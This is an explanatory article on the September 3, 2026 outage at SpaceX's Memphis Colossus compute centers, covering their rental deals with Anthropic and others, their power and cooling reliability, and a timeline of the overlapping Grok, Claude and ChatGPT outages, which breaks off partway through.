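# The September 2026 Outage at SpaceX's Memphis Compute Center

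## Grok, the Memphis compute centers and the companies that rent them

On September 3, 2026, an outage at a SpaceX compute center in Memphis, Tennessee, took the chatbot Grok offline for three hours and 37 minutes, according to the company's incident record, cited in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes a post in which SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, apologized to Grok's users and to "our impacted compute partners", whom it did not name.

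SpaceXAI calls a data center filled with AI chips a "compute center" and an outside company that uses those chips a "compute partner." By the summer of 2026, its partners included Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes with Grok.

SpaceXAI began in 2023 as xAI, a separate company that Elon Musk founded. xAI bought the social network X, and SpaceX then bought xAI on February 2, 2026 (*SpaceX Files Its S-1*, 2026). xAI was later renamed SpaceXAI, a change that Congressman Frank Pallone (2026) noted in a letter to Musk that July. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and much of what outsiders know about the Memphis centers comes from the prospectus it had to file first, *S-1/A#2*. The prospectus was written to help sell shares, so its favorable descriptions should be read with some skepticism. Its contract terms and chip counts are more reliable, because a company answers to its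 investors for facts of that kind.

Grok is a family of large language models. The first version came out in November 2023 and version 4.3 in April 2026, and Grok-5 was in training that spring. SpaceX counted about 117 million people who used Grok's AI features in the month to March 31, 2026, out of some 550 million monthly users of Grok and X together. People use the models through phone apps, a website, X and plugins for office software. Developers use an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the models.

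### From the app to the chips

When someone types a question into the Grok phone app, the app confirms that the user has signed in. It then sends the question and the earlier part of the conversation to SpaceXAI's servers, because the app contains no model. Routing software there looks for a group of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models train and run) that already has the right model loaded and room for one more request.

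A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which must be loaded into the chips' own memory before any work can start. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 13 of them, joined by fast links and working as one machine. The chips break the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate one new token of the answer. They add that token to the text and calculate the next one, repeating this until the answer is complete. Engineers call this process inference, as distinct from training, in which the parameters change. The finished tokens travel back to the phone along the same route.

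Grok cannot answer without working GPUs, because a phone cannot run a model of this size and a router with no working GPUs behind it can only return an error. The September 3 entries on SpaceXAI's status page are consistent with this. Sign-on, the developers' console, the documentation and the company website were all listed as available, while Grok on iOS, on Android, on the web and inside X was marked "Models outage", as were both of the API's American regions. Users could therefore open the app and log in, but they got no answers from Grok. The API's European region was still listed as available, so either some Grok models were running outside Memphis or nobody had marked that region as down.

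The routing layer can also fail while the chips behind it are working. eWeek reported that OpenAI blamed "a routing error" for trouble with ChatGPT the same morning. Routing and chip failures look much alike to users, which is one reason it is hard for outsiders to tell what caused each outage when several happen on the same day.

An operator can keep a service running during an outage by moving requests to a second site, which is called failover. The second site needs spare GPUs with the same model already in memory. Keeping GPUs idle was especially expensive for SpaceX in 2026, when rivals were willing to pay it more than a billion dollars a month to use its chips.

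### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

The older of the two Memphis sites, Colossus 1, occupies a former Electrolux factory on Paul R. Lowry Road. SpaceX brought the first 100,000 or so H100s online there in 122 days, a figure it has advertised ever since. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centers using satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings. Its *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates the site's power at 139 megawatts in September 2024, 278 in February 2025 and 340 by July 2025, after 30,000 newer chips had arrived. The estimate was still 340 megawatts in June 2026, with Anthropic as the only user.

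Those megawatts are IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. Colossus 1 held 276,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 with only about 230,000 chips, because each of its 30,000 newest chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

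Colossus 2 is newer and much larger. Land clearing began in February 2025, and SpaceX says it brought the first cluster of about 110,000 chips online in 91 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), updated on August 12, puts the site at 239 megawatts in October 2025, 490 megawatts in early April 2026 and 946 megawatts from mid-June. At 946 megawatts, the site has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, about four times the capacity of Colossus 1, at an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion. Epoch AI lists the users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. A third building, whose roof was half finished in June, should bring the site to about 1,531 megawatts in early 2027.

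The 946-megawatt figure is approximate. Epoch AI checked it against the cooling equipment visible in June, which could support about 850 megawatts, and the on-site power supply, which could support about 900. SpaceX publishes a different measure, the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one draws. This was 1.0 gigawatt for both sites combined at the end of March 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts in the August quarterly results, up from 0.4 a year before. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to just under 1.3 gigawatts. That is fairly close to SpaceX's figure, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took some of its chip counts from SpaceX's filing.

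In its prospectus, SpaceX defines Colossus 2 as a group of data centers, some in Memphis and some across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, but press reports sometimes refer to three sites and a "Colossus 3". SpaceXAI did not identify the building when it apologized for an outage at "our Memphis compute center".

### How a rival became a tenant

Early in 2026 Musk was calling Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. In May he wrote that he had spent time with the company's senior staff and that "no one set off my evil detector". He also said he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) records in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

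Anthropic was short of chips. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and according to Morningstar it had been rationing access to its products. Anthropic and SpaceX announced their agreement on May 6. Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, by the end of May. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* also announced that the company was doubling the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for paying customers and would no longer lower them for some of those customers at busy hours.

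Both companies wrote that the new chips would directly improve capacity for subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, Anthropic's plans for individuals. That suggests Anthropic meant to use at least part of Colossus 1 for inference. Customers notice when a chatbot fails because it has lost its chips, but they may never hear about an interrupted training run, which can resume from its last saved state.

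Memphis was one of several sources of computing power for Anthropic. In the same announcement, Anthropic listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026; another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027; $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud; and a $50 billion building program with the data-center company Fluidstack. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. How much of Claude would stop if Memphis stopped therefore depends on how Anthropic spreads its traffic, and cannot be determined from megawatts alone.

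The price came out two weeks later, when SpaceX filed its prospectus. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported on May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. In the prospectus, SpaceX describes agreements that cover about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, though several later summaries, including one by the data-center writer Mike Bavto (2026), wrongly attach the price to Colossus 1 alone. If Colossus 1 supplies some 220,000 of the GPUs, Anthropic rents roughly 105,000 more at Colossus 2. It pays an average of about $3,850 a month for each GPU.

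Outsiders were slow to notice the second site. Willison wrote in his first notes on the agreement that SpaceXAI was keeping Colossus 2 for its own work, then corrected this on June 11. Epoch AI dates Anthropic's use of Colossus 2 from June. From then on, SpaceXAI and Anthropic shared the site, so a fault in its common power supply could in principle affect Grok and Claude at the same time.

Despite the three-year term, either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk has called the arrangement a 180-day lease, though the contract runs to 2029. He was probably describing the shortest time for which both sides are bound, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. He also claimed a right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", which Willison called a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. On the published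 terms, though, SpaceX can end the agreements without giving any such reason, and it told investors it might want the capacity for its own projects.

### Why Colossus 1 was free

Musk's account does not explain why SpaceX, which was racing for computing power, moved its training out of a site with more than 220,000 GPUs and then rented the whole site to a competitor instead of finding another use for it. Ed Ludlow (2026) reported an explanation in Bloomberg on June 12. His article, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, cited people familiar with the matter who said that SpaceX had run into technical trouble developing and running Grok at Colossus 1. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once, but the connection between Colossus 1 and the other two was too slow.

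The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* summarizes the rest of Bloomberg's report. The other campuses are more than ten miles from Colossus 1, and the network equipment at Colossus 1 was aging. The site also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer campuses have more uniform chips.

Both problems come from the way large training runs work. Usually, each group of GPUs takes a share of the training data and calculates how the parameters should change. All the groups must then exchange and combine their results before any group can start the next step. This happens many thousands of times. If the link to one building is slow, the GPUs in every other building wait for it at every step. Ten miles of optical fiber delays a signal by less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone is probably a small part of the trouble. The more likely limit is the amount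 of data that the older links could carry.

Mixing faster and slower chips causes the same kind of waiting. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as equal to about two and a half H100s, so if both get the same share of the work, the Blackwell chip finishes early and sits idle for 60% of the step. Engineers can give the slower chips smaller shares, but this makes the system more complicated and adds ways for it to fail.

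Inference tolerates mixed chips and slow links far better than training does. Each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips in one building and does not need to exchange data with the other copies. Anthropic could run some copies of Claude on the H100s and others on the Blackwell chips without sending calculations across Memphis. A site poorly suited to a training run across three campuses could therefore still serve a chatbot well, which would explain why the building was more useful to Anthropic than to its owner. It does not explain everything in Bloomberg's report, because Ludlow's sources described trouble running Grok as well as developing it, and a slow link to another campus should have little effect on running a model.

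The sources are anonymous, but SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) supports part of their account. It lists H100, H200 and GB200 chips at Colossus 1; the first two belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and the third to Blackwell. The report is also consistent with Musk's statement that training had moved, and Bloomberg's sources gave a reason for the move. It is harder to reconcile with the prospectus, in which SpaceX claims a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one whose chips work together as one machine. SpaceX reached a gigawatt that spring only by counting both sites, and Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 490 megawatts in early April. If Colossus 1 could not usefully join in, the coherent cluster was closer to half a gigawatt.

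It is less clear whether Colossus 1 had been running Grok for users before the lease. The night before the announcement, SpaceXAI gave developers less than two weeks' notice that it would withdraw eight older models from its API on May 15. Willison wondered whether those models had been running at Colossus 1. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that they were.

### The other tenants

Cursor's maker, Anysphere, signed a compute agreement with SpaceX on April 19, 2026, before Anthropic did. SpaceX supplies GPU capacity in exchange for staff, data, prompts, code and technical know-how, which SpaceXAI can use to improve Grok. The two companies jointly own any models they develop together. SpaceX also obtained an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, and would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had decided not to. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX agreed to the purchase before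 the end of June and expected to complete it in the third quarter, so by September Cursor was either already part of SpaceX or about to be. SpaceX did not say which site houses Cursor's chips, but Epoch AI places them at Colossus 2.

Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup that develops openly downloadable models, agreed in June to rent GB300 chips at Colossus 2. It pays $150 million a month from July 1, 2026 through 2029, and the deal can be ended on the same terms, with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. The full term comes to about $6.3 billion, according to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC. Epoch AI's August update does not list Reflection among the users of Colossus 2, so the list is probably incomplete.

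Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 GPUs, with payments starting only in October, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) and other reports. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported talks with the Pentagon about running AI models in SpaceX's data centers. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, an overview of the sites by the newsletter Measured AI, lists classified US government work among their uses.

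Within a few months, renting out computing capacity had come to supply most of SpaceX's AI revenue. SiliconANGLE reported that the AI segment took in $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $1.6 billion from cloud contracts, but still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A Moody's analyst told Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez, for *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (2026), that SpaceX could charge a premium for existing capacity because demand for AI chips exceeds supply and a large data center can take years to build. According to Bavto, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, spoke of earning back the capital in less than a year.

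The customers can leave quickly because their contracts have 90-day exit clauses. Over their full terms, the contracts with Anthropic, Google and Reflection would bring in about $81 billion, but the cloud agreements signed in the second quarter carried only $14.1 billion in contracted sales. The exit clauses probably explain most of that gap. Sridhar Tayur, who teaches operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that tenants might leave once cheaper capacity appeared. They could also leave if they lost confidence in the site's reliability.

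The table sets out the known arrangements as they stood at the end of August 2026.

| Tenant | Site | Start | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI; SpaceX named no site | Agreement of April 19, 2026; date of first use not public | Staff, data, code and know-how; cash value not public |
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 | Announced May 6, 2026, with access due the same month | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029, covering both sites; reduced fee for May and June 2026 not public |
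| Anthropic | Part of Colossus 2 | June 2026, according to Epoch AI | Included in the fee above; split between the sites not public |
| Reflection | Colossus 2 | June 2026, with the full fee from July 1 | $150 million a month through 2029 |
| Google | Colossus complex; exact site not specified | Payments from October 2026 | $920 million a month to June 2029 |

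## Power, cooling and reliability before the outage

The Memphis compute centers need uninterrupted electricity, and cold water or air to remove the heat it produces. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a city the size of Boston, according to Shannon Miller, founder of the micro-grid company Mainspring Energy (cited in Malik, 2026, *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*). At that scale, a fault that lasts seconds can keep a chatbot offline for hours.

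### How a large GPU site stays up

Power normally arrives from the utility at high voltage. A substation near the site lowers the voltage, and cables and switchgear divide the power among the halls and then the racks, each of which has its own feed. A site that cannot get enough power from the utility can generate its own, usually with gas turbines.

Utilities and turbines sometimes fail, so a conventional data center has two further layers of backup. The first is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries near the machines with an inverter that turns the batteries' direct current into the alternating current most equipment uses. A server can run for only about 20 milliseconds without power, so the UPS has to act within that time. Its batteries usually last a few minutes, long enough for the second layer, diesel generators outside, to start up and take over. The generators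 can then run for as long as trucks keep bringing fuel. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours in July 2026, and that the site ran on its diesel generators instead and neighbors complained of burning lungs.

Cooling is just as important, because almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In the newest machines, pumps circulate liquid through metal plates pressed against the chips, and large refrigeration machines called chillers move the heat outdoors. The pumps and chillers also run on electricity, so they need their own backup power. If the chips stay on while the chillers are off, heat builds up.

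Engineers describe spare equipment in terms of N, the number of units a site needs at full load. If a site needs ten chillers, an N+1 design has eleven, so the site can still run at full load if one breaks. A 2N design has twenty, in two sets of ten with separate pipes and power feeds, so the site can lose a whole set and still do so.

One spare chiller greatly reduces the time a site is short of cooling. If each chiller is out of service 1% of the time and failures are independent, a site that needs ten chillers and has exactly ten will be at least one short for 9.6% of the year (1 − 0.99^10), or about 35 days. An eleventh chiller cuts this to about 0.5%, or just under two days. A full duplicate system costs far more and helps mainly with faults that hit many units together, such as a burst pipe or a dead power feed, which this calculation leaves out.

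Operators usually state their targets as uptime. An uptime of 99.9% allows 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year, and 99.999% allows about five minutes. Microsoft requires 99.999% for a planned campus in West Texas, and the developer told Malik that the extra engineering had delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028. Many AI sites do much worse. A person who works on financing such facilities told her that some were running at closer to 80%, or 73 days offline a year.

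### From a short fault to a long outage

Suppose a site has no UPS or generators, and its power line fails for two seconds. The machines switch off almost at once, and users lose every answer in progress. A training run loses all work since its last saved state, or checkpoint. If the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, the average loss is half an hour of work, or 50,000 GPU-hours for a run on 100,000 GPUs. The chillers stop too, and their compressors typically can't restart for several minutes because the pressure inside has to even out first. The operator also has to restart the servers.

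When the cooling fails and the power stays on, staff have slightly longer to react. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that about 200 megawatts of cooling would serve roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is about 1.8 kilowatts of heat per chip, or 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72. If the plates and pipes that serve one rack hold 50 kilograms of water (an illustrative figure), that water warms by about 0.6°C per second without cooling, or more than 35°C in a minute. The chips slow down to prevent damage and then switch off. A large tank of chilled water can give staff a few more minutes if the pumps still work.

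At about 1:45 p.m. on August 29, 2025, one of the UPS units failed in the data center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research center on Long Island, and 1.2 megawatts of power went offline. Staff described the incident four days later in a set of slides, *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025). Up to 40 racks of computing equipment and up to 40 racks of storage and infrastructure went down. Staff noticed the problem when the diesel generators started. The UPS failure also stopped every chiller and water pump in the data center. The room overheated because the computers that still had power kept producing heat, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the load.

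Engineers traced the fault to a blown inverter. They bypassed it by reconnecting the affected circuits directly to the utility, then restarted the chillers and pumps, and finally the computers. The data center was running again, but any significant dip in the utility's supply could now switch the machines off.

Brookhaven's cooling system had three sets of chillers and pumps, each on a different UPS, so the loss of one UPS should have stopped only one set. All three stopped, and when the staff wrote their slides, they did not yet know why, or why the broken UPS had failed to switch over to the generators. The incident shows how a single bad part can turn a power fault into a cooling failure, even at a site with spare equipment. It is not evidence about what happened in Memphis, where the equipment and scale are different.

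### Why the restart takes hours

A large GPU site has to come back in order, because each stage depends on the one before it.

1. Power. Staff have to find the fault before they re-energize anything, or they may send current into a damaged cable. They then close the breakers in stages, since thousands of power supplies that switch on together can draw enough current to trip the system again.
2. Cooling. The pumps start first and the chillers after them. The water has to return to its working temperature before the machines can run at full power, and technicians check for leaks in pipes that have just heated up and cooled down again.
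3. Network and storage. The servers load their software from storage machines and communicate through thousands of switches, so all of this has to work before the GPUs can do anything useful.
4. Servers and models. Each server starts up and tests its chips. If 1% of the chips fail at a site with 100,000, technicians have 1,000 to replace or work around. Then the models have to load. A thousand copies of a 1,000-gigabyte model come to a million gigabytes. If the storage system can deliver 500 gigabytes a second, that takes 33 minutes. Servers that already have a copy can pass it on to others, which shortens the wait.
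5. Traffic. Impatient users and automatic programs have been resending their requests throughout the outage. If the routing software sends all of them to the first few groups of GPUs that are ready, those groups will be overloaded and the service will fail again. Operators therefore admit a small share of the traffic and raise it gradually.

If each stage took only half an hour, the restart would take two and a half hours. Some stages can overlap, particularly when only some halls have lost power, but finding the fault can take much longer than half an hour.

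### Turbines that came before the grid

SpaceXAI's sites relied on gas turbines from the start because the turbines arrived before the grid connection. Musk switched on Colossus 1 in July 2024, but its 150-megawatt substation did not deliver power until November, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin as data centers rush to turn on*. The site eventually had 35 turbines, according to Congressman Pallone's July letter to Musk (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2026).

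SpaceXAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi. In August 2025 a consultant for the company told state regulators that it planned 16 temporary turbines there. Using court filings, Pallone counted 18 by the end of that month, at least 27 by early January 2026, 57 by May 9 and at least 60 in June. Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that Mississippi regulators had counted 69 by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Residents and civil rights groups have sued over noise, pollution and the lack of air permits.

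The 1,775 megawatts are nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of the power used by Colossus 2's computing equipment, but not all of the difference was spare capacity. Cooling takes a share of the power, and turbines lose output in summer heat and need regular servicing. Epoch AI estimated that the on-site supply could support about 900 megawatts of computing, which leaves little to spare. Spare turbines also wouldn't help if the fault were in the lines or switchgear between Southaven and Memphis.

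By August 31, SpaceXAI had powered down 11 of the turbines and said it would continue to remove the temporary units (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The outage came three days later, but no known evidence connects it to the shutdowns.

Turbines are also a poor match for the way AI training uses power. The GPUs in a training run calculate and pause in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* quotes Meta's engineers, who described instant swings of tens of megawatts when they trained the Llama models. A turbine generator's heavy rotor has to spin at a nearly constant speed. When the load jumps, the rotor slows, the controls add fuel, and the blades get hotter. When the load drops, the reverse happens. Repeating this cycle thousands of times a day can crack the metal.

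Two news organizations reported such damage in Memphis. According to *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), CNBC's documentary of July 16, 2026 reported that the original plan was to run Colossus off the grid on leased turbines. The documentary said the data center's load was "blowing out" the turbines, so xAI returned to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, and kept gas units and batteries as backup. Three weeks later, one of more than three dozen power experts Malik interviewed told her that turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that batteries had been installed to smooth the load. SpaceX didn't respond to her request for comment.

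These reports support each other, though Malik's rests on one unnamed person. The claim that the damage forced xAI back to the grid is less certain. xAI had always called the turbines temporary, and a company waiting for a substation would connect to it whether or not its turbines were cracking.

The problem also affects other companies' data centers. Malik's sources described broken cranks in small gas engines and cracked turbines at much smaller data centers in Britain. Worn equipment can also cause arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors and may damage the chips. Axios reported that a campus in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe developed for OpenAI's Stargate program, went offline for days at a time because of power and cooling trouble.

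### The batteries

Engineers commonly smooth the load in one of two ways. They can have the GPUs run dummy calculations during the pauses, which keeps the power draw level but wastes tens of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year at a gigawatt site. Or they can install large batteries, which absorb power when the chips pause and release it when they start again. SemiAnalysis reported that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for Memphis. Each is about the size of a shipping container.

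Large batteries can also serve as backup. In March 2026 xAI said that an expanded Megapack installation would provide enough backup power for all of Memphis, according to Basenor's *xAI Building 1.2GW Power Plant to Run Its AI Supercomputer*. A satellite image from July showed 720 Megapacks, and executives of the company and its utility called the installation the nation's biggest battery, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI had confirmed the number or published specifications by mid-September, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). The batteries are at Colossus 2 and could let the campus go off the grid for four hours when the Tennessee Valley Authority asks large customers to cut demand.

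Four hours of battery power is plausible. A recent Megapack stores roughly 4 megawatt-hours, so 720 of them would hold about 2,900 megawatt-hours. That would run 946 megawatts of computing for about three hours, or a somewhat smaller load for four.

With such a reserve, Colossus 2 should be able to survive a brief loss of its grid or turbine supply, but this depends on how SpaceXAI set up the batteries. They have to be charged, sit on the same side of the fault as the machines, and pick up the whole load within milliseconds. Most of this is unnecessary if an operator wants only to smooth the load, and the operator may then keep the batteries half full so that they can absorb power as well as release it. A site with one of the world's largest batteries can therefore still lose power when a line fails. Smoothing also wears batteries out. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data-center reliability,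 and others in the industry told Malik that operators have sometimes had to replace such batteries within months or even weeks.

### Reports from inside the company

Most public information about reliability at the Memphis sites comes from The Information, a subscription technology news site. Its reporting began before SpaceX's June 2026 share sale, when the company was telling investors that the first two chip clusters at its second data center had come online for about a quarter of the industry's usual cost. Theo Wayt and Valida Pau wrote in The Information that building so quickly and cheaply had caused reliability problems with the temporary power and cooling equipment, which could add to costs later.

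Grace Kay's more detailed article, The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*, came out before the outage. The Chinese financial news service 第一财经 published a brief on it, *SpaceX据悉改组数据中心领导层* (2026), at 22:53 on September 1. If that is China time, it was 9:53 that morning in Memphis, two days before Grok went down. The timing makes the article more credible, because Kay's sources could not have shaped their accounts to explain the outage.

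凤凰网's *消息称SpaceX数据中心出现工程、稳定性问题，马斯克调整建设团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, says four people told Kay that some of the company's facilities had run for months without backup cooling or power because xAI had hurried to open them. This raised the risk of outages. Two people linked a recent change of managers to engineering and stability problems at the data centers, and said the Tennessee and Mississippi sites still had reliability trouble. Shopifreaks' *SpaceX replaces AI data center leaders with rocket executives after reliability problems* (2026), a short English summary, leaves out the word "some", so it may overstate how widespread the lack of backups was.

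Kay's sources described equipment missing during early construction, which does not show that the sites still lacked backups in September 2026. xAI was advertising its batteries as backup power by March. In April, Musk suggested that Colossus 2 needed more work. In a post that House Energy and Commerce Democrats quoted, he postponed a promised water recycling plant until the company had finished the site and made it "extremely stable".

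The number of chillers also suggests that margins may have been thin. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 on August 22, 2025, less than six months after xAI bought the main warehouse. It estimated that they could serve about 110,000 GB200 chips, and SpaceX has said its first cluster there had about 110,000. If both figures are right, the site had almost no spare cooling at that point. But both are round numbers, and xAI may have added more chillers before it ran the cluster at full load.

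A second article, The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, followed about a week after the outage. The most detailed public summary of it is 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, written on or about September 10. According to The Information's sources, the first two data centers opened with only a fraction of the redundancy that the big cloud companies build in, so one equipment failure could stop a whole cluster. In the early days, researchers had to put projects aside for hours and lost some of their training progress because of frequent power cuts.

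The sources traced much of this to the way xAI built. It brought in thousands of contractors and had them lay cooling pipes, power cables and network lines in the same area at the same time, whereas most builders would finish one job before starting the next. Team members also had wide freedom to buy equipment, and they ended up with mixed specifications. That makes a site harder to keep running, because a spare part for one unit may not fit another and technicians have to learn several systems.

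The people who spoke to The Information for the second article may have had the outage in mind, and readers cannot tell whether they were former managers, their successors or somebody else. New managers have a reason to stress the faults they inherited. Still, the main claim matches the earlier articles, which were published before the outage. Other outlets' summaries add no independent support because they all repeat The Information.

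### New managers and a redesign

Musk began replacing the data-center managers more than two months before the outage. In late June he put Wesley Salandro in charge of the team, replacing Dan Rowland, who had led infrastructure engineering and had once reported directly to Musk. Salandro had spent more than seven years at SpaceX and had been vice president of production for its Falcon and Dragon programs. Rowland left soon afterward. Jake Palmer, who ran the physical infrastructure, left in late July, according to Shopifreaks. 杨 reported that the data centers' heads of purchasing and finance also left, and that a person who had helped design the sites joined the infrastructure team at Anthropic, SpaceX's largest tenant.

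SpaceX filled the gaps mostly from its other businesses. Logan McConnell came from Starbase, its launch site in Texas, where he had run product support operations. An engineer from Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, came to help with civil engineering, and SpaceX advertised several more jobs in that field. It also asked its rocket and Starlink engineers to volunteer for six to eight weeks of work on the data centers. More than 1,300 signed up, and over 300 of them had joined in the month before The Information's second article.

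Salandro's team set out to reverse xAI's approach, which had been to run a site while still building it and add the spare equipment later. The team wanted more backup power and cooling, fuller tests before a data center opened, and less temporary equipment. It also began redesigning parts of some existing sites. A new layer of middle managers took over some decisions that on-site employees had made themselves, including what to buy. This change should make the equipment more uniform, but it also slows the work.

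Slower construction is expensive for SpaceX, which sells computing capacity as fast as it can build it. The company planned to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in June to more than 2 by the end of 2026. Two of Kay's sources said it had already postponed new data centers outside Memphis several times, including in Texas. The Information's sources expected the redesign to slow the expansion further, although they thought SpaceX might not give up fast building entirely. Musk appeared to support the change, and two people said he had been visiting the Memphis sites almost every week, usually on Sundays.

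The new managers had little time to change the equipment before the outage. Salandro had been in charge for about ten weeks by September 3, and most of the volunteers had arrived only a few weeks earlier. Large generators, transformers and chillers often take many months to order and install, so the sites were probably still running mostly on the equipment xAI had chosen.

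## The outage of September 3, 2026, hour by hour

According to SpaceXAI, Grok's outage began at 13:30 UTC on Thursday, September 3 (8:30 a.m. in Memphis and 6:30 a.m. on the Pacific coast). Claude had begun to fail a few minutes earlier, and ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. Grok was the last of the three to recover.

### Where the times come from

Most of the times in this section come from the incident logs on providers' own status pages. Staff may enter either when a fault began or when they noticed it, and they can change the start time later, so a difference of a few minutes between two accounts means little.

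The start of Grok's outage is less certain than its end. WIRED reported that SpaceXAI posted "investigating outage" at 13:30, but Android Authority's *Is Grok not working for you?* (2026) reported that complaints began at about 13:00 on Downdetector, a site that collects problem reports from users. Grok may have been failing for some people half an hour before SpaceXAI said so, although a popular service attracts a few complaints at any hour. WIRED reported that SpaceXAI closed the incident at 17:05, while eWeek reported that the outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes, which puts the end at 17:07, counting from 13:30. SpaceXAI opened a separate incident for each affected product, so both times may be right.

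Claude's errors began at 13:23, according to WIRED and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Anthropic's first notice came at 13:26, according to *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) on IsDown, a monitoring service that copies providers' notices. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but its own times put Claude's errors seven minutes before Grok's. The failures began too close together and were recorded too imprecisely for anyone outside the companies to tell which service failed first.

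ChatGPT's outage is the hardest to time. OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error began affecting ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, at about 14:43, and that a fix was in place by about 15:17. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) adds that OpenAI's status page later recorded "another period" of errors. That may be the incident in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), another monitoring service's copy. It shows OpenAI starting to investigate at 14:58, applying a remedy at 15:50 and declaring the problem resolved at 16:55.

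There may have been only one fault. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), saved four days later, lists an incident with the same title and wording, but puts the investigation at 14:43 and the remedy at 15:17. OpenAI gave WIRED the same times, so it may have corrected the dates on its original notices. Tom's Guide's *Are OpenAI and Claude down?* quoted the notice about the remedy at 15:33, before the 15:50 that Pulsetic gives for it, but reported that OpenAI was still listing problems at 15:52. The main fault probably lasted 34 minutes, though some users may have had trouble for much longer.

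A third tracker, Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, supports OpenAI's start time, since its complaints began at 14:42.

| UTC | Pacific | Service | Event | Whose record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 13:00 | 6:00 a.m. | Grok | First complaints | Downdetector users, via Android Authority |
| 13:23 or 13:26 | 6:23 or 6:26 a.m. | Claude | Errors begin on several models | Anthropic: 13:23 via WIRED and CircleID; 13:26 via IsDown |
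| 13:30 | 6:30 a.m. | Grok | Outage begins | SpaceXAI, via WIRED |
| 13:41 | 6:41 a.m. | Claude | Anthropic has identified the cause | Anthropic, via IsDown |
| 13:50 | 6:50 a.m. | Claude | Anthropic lists seven affected models | Anthropic, via IsDown |
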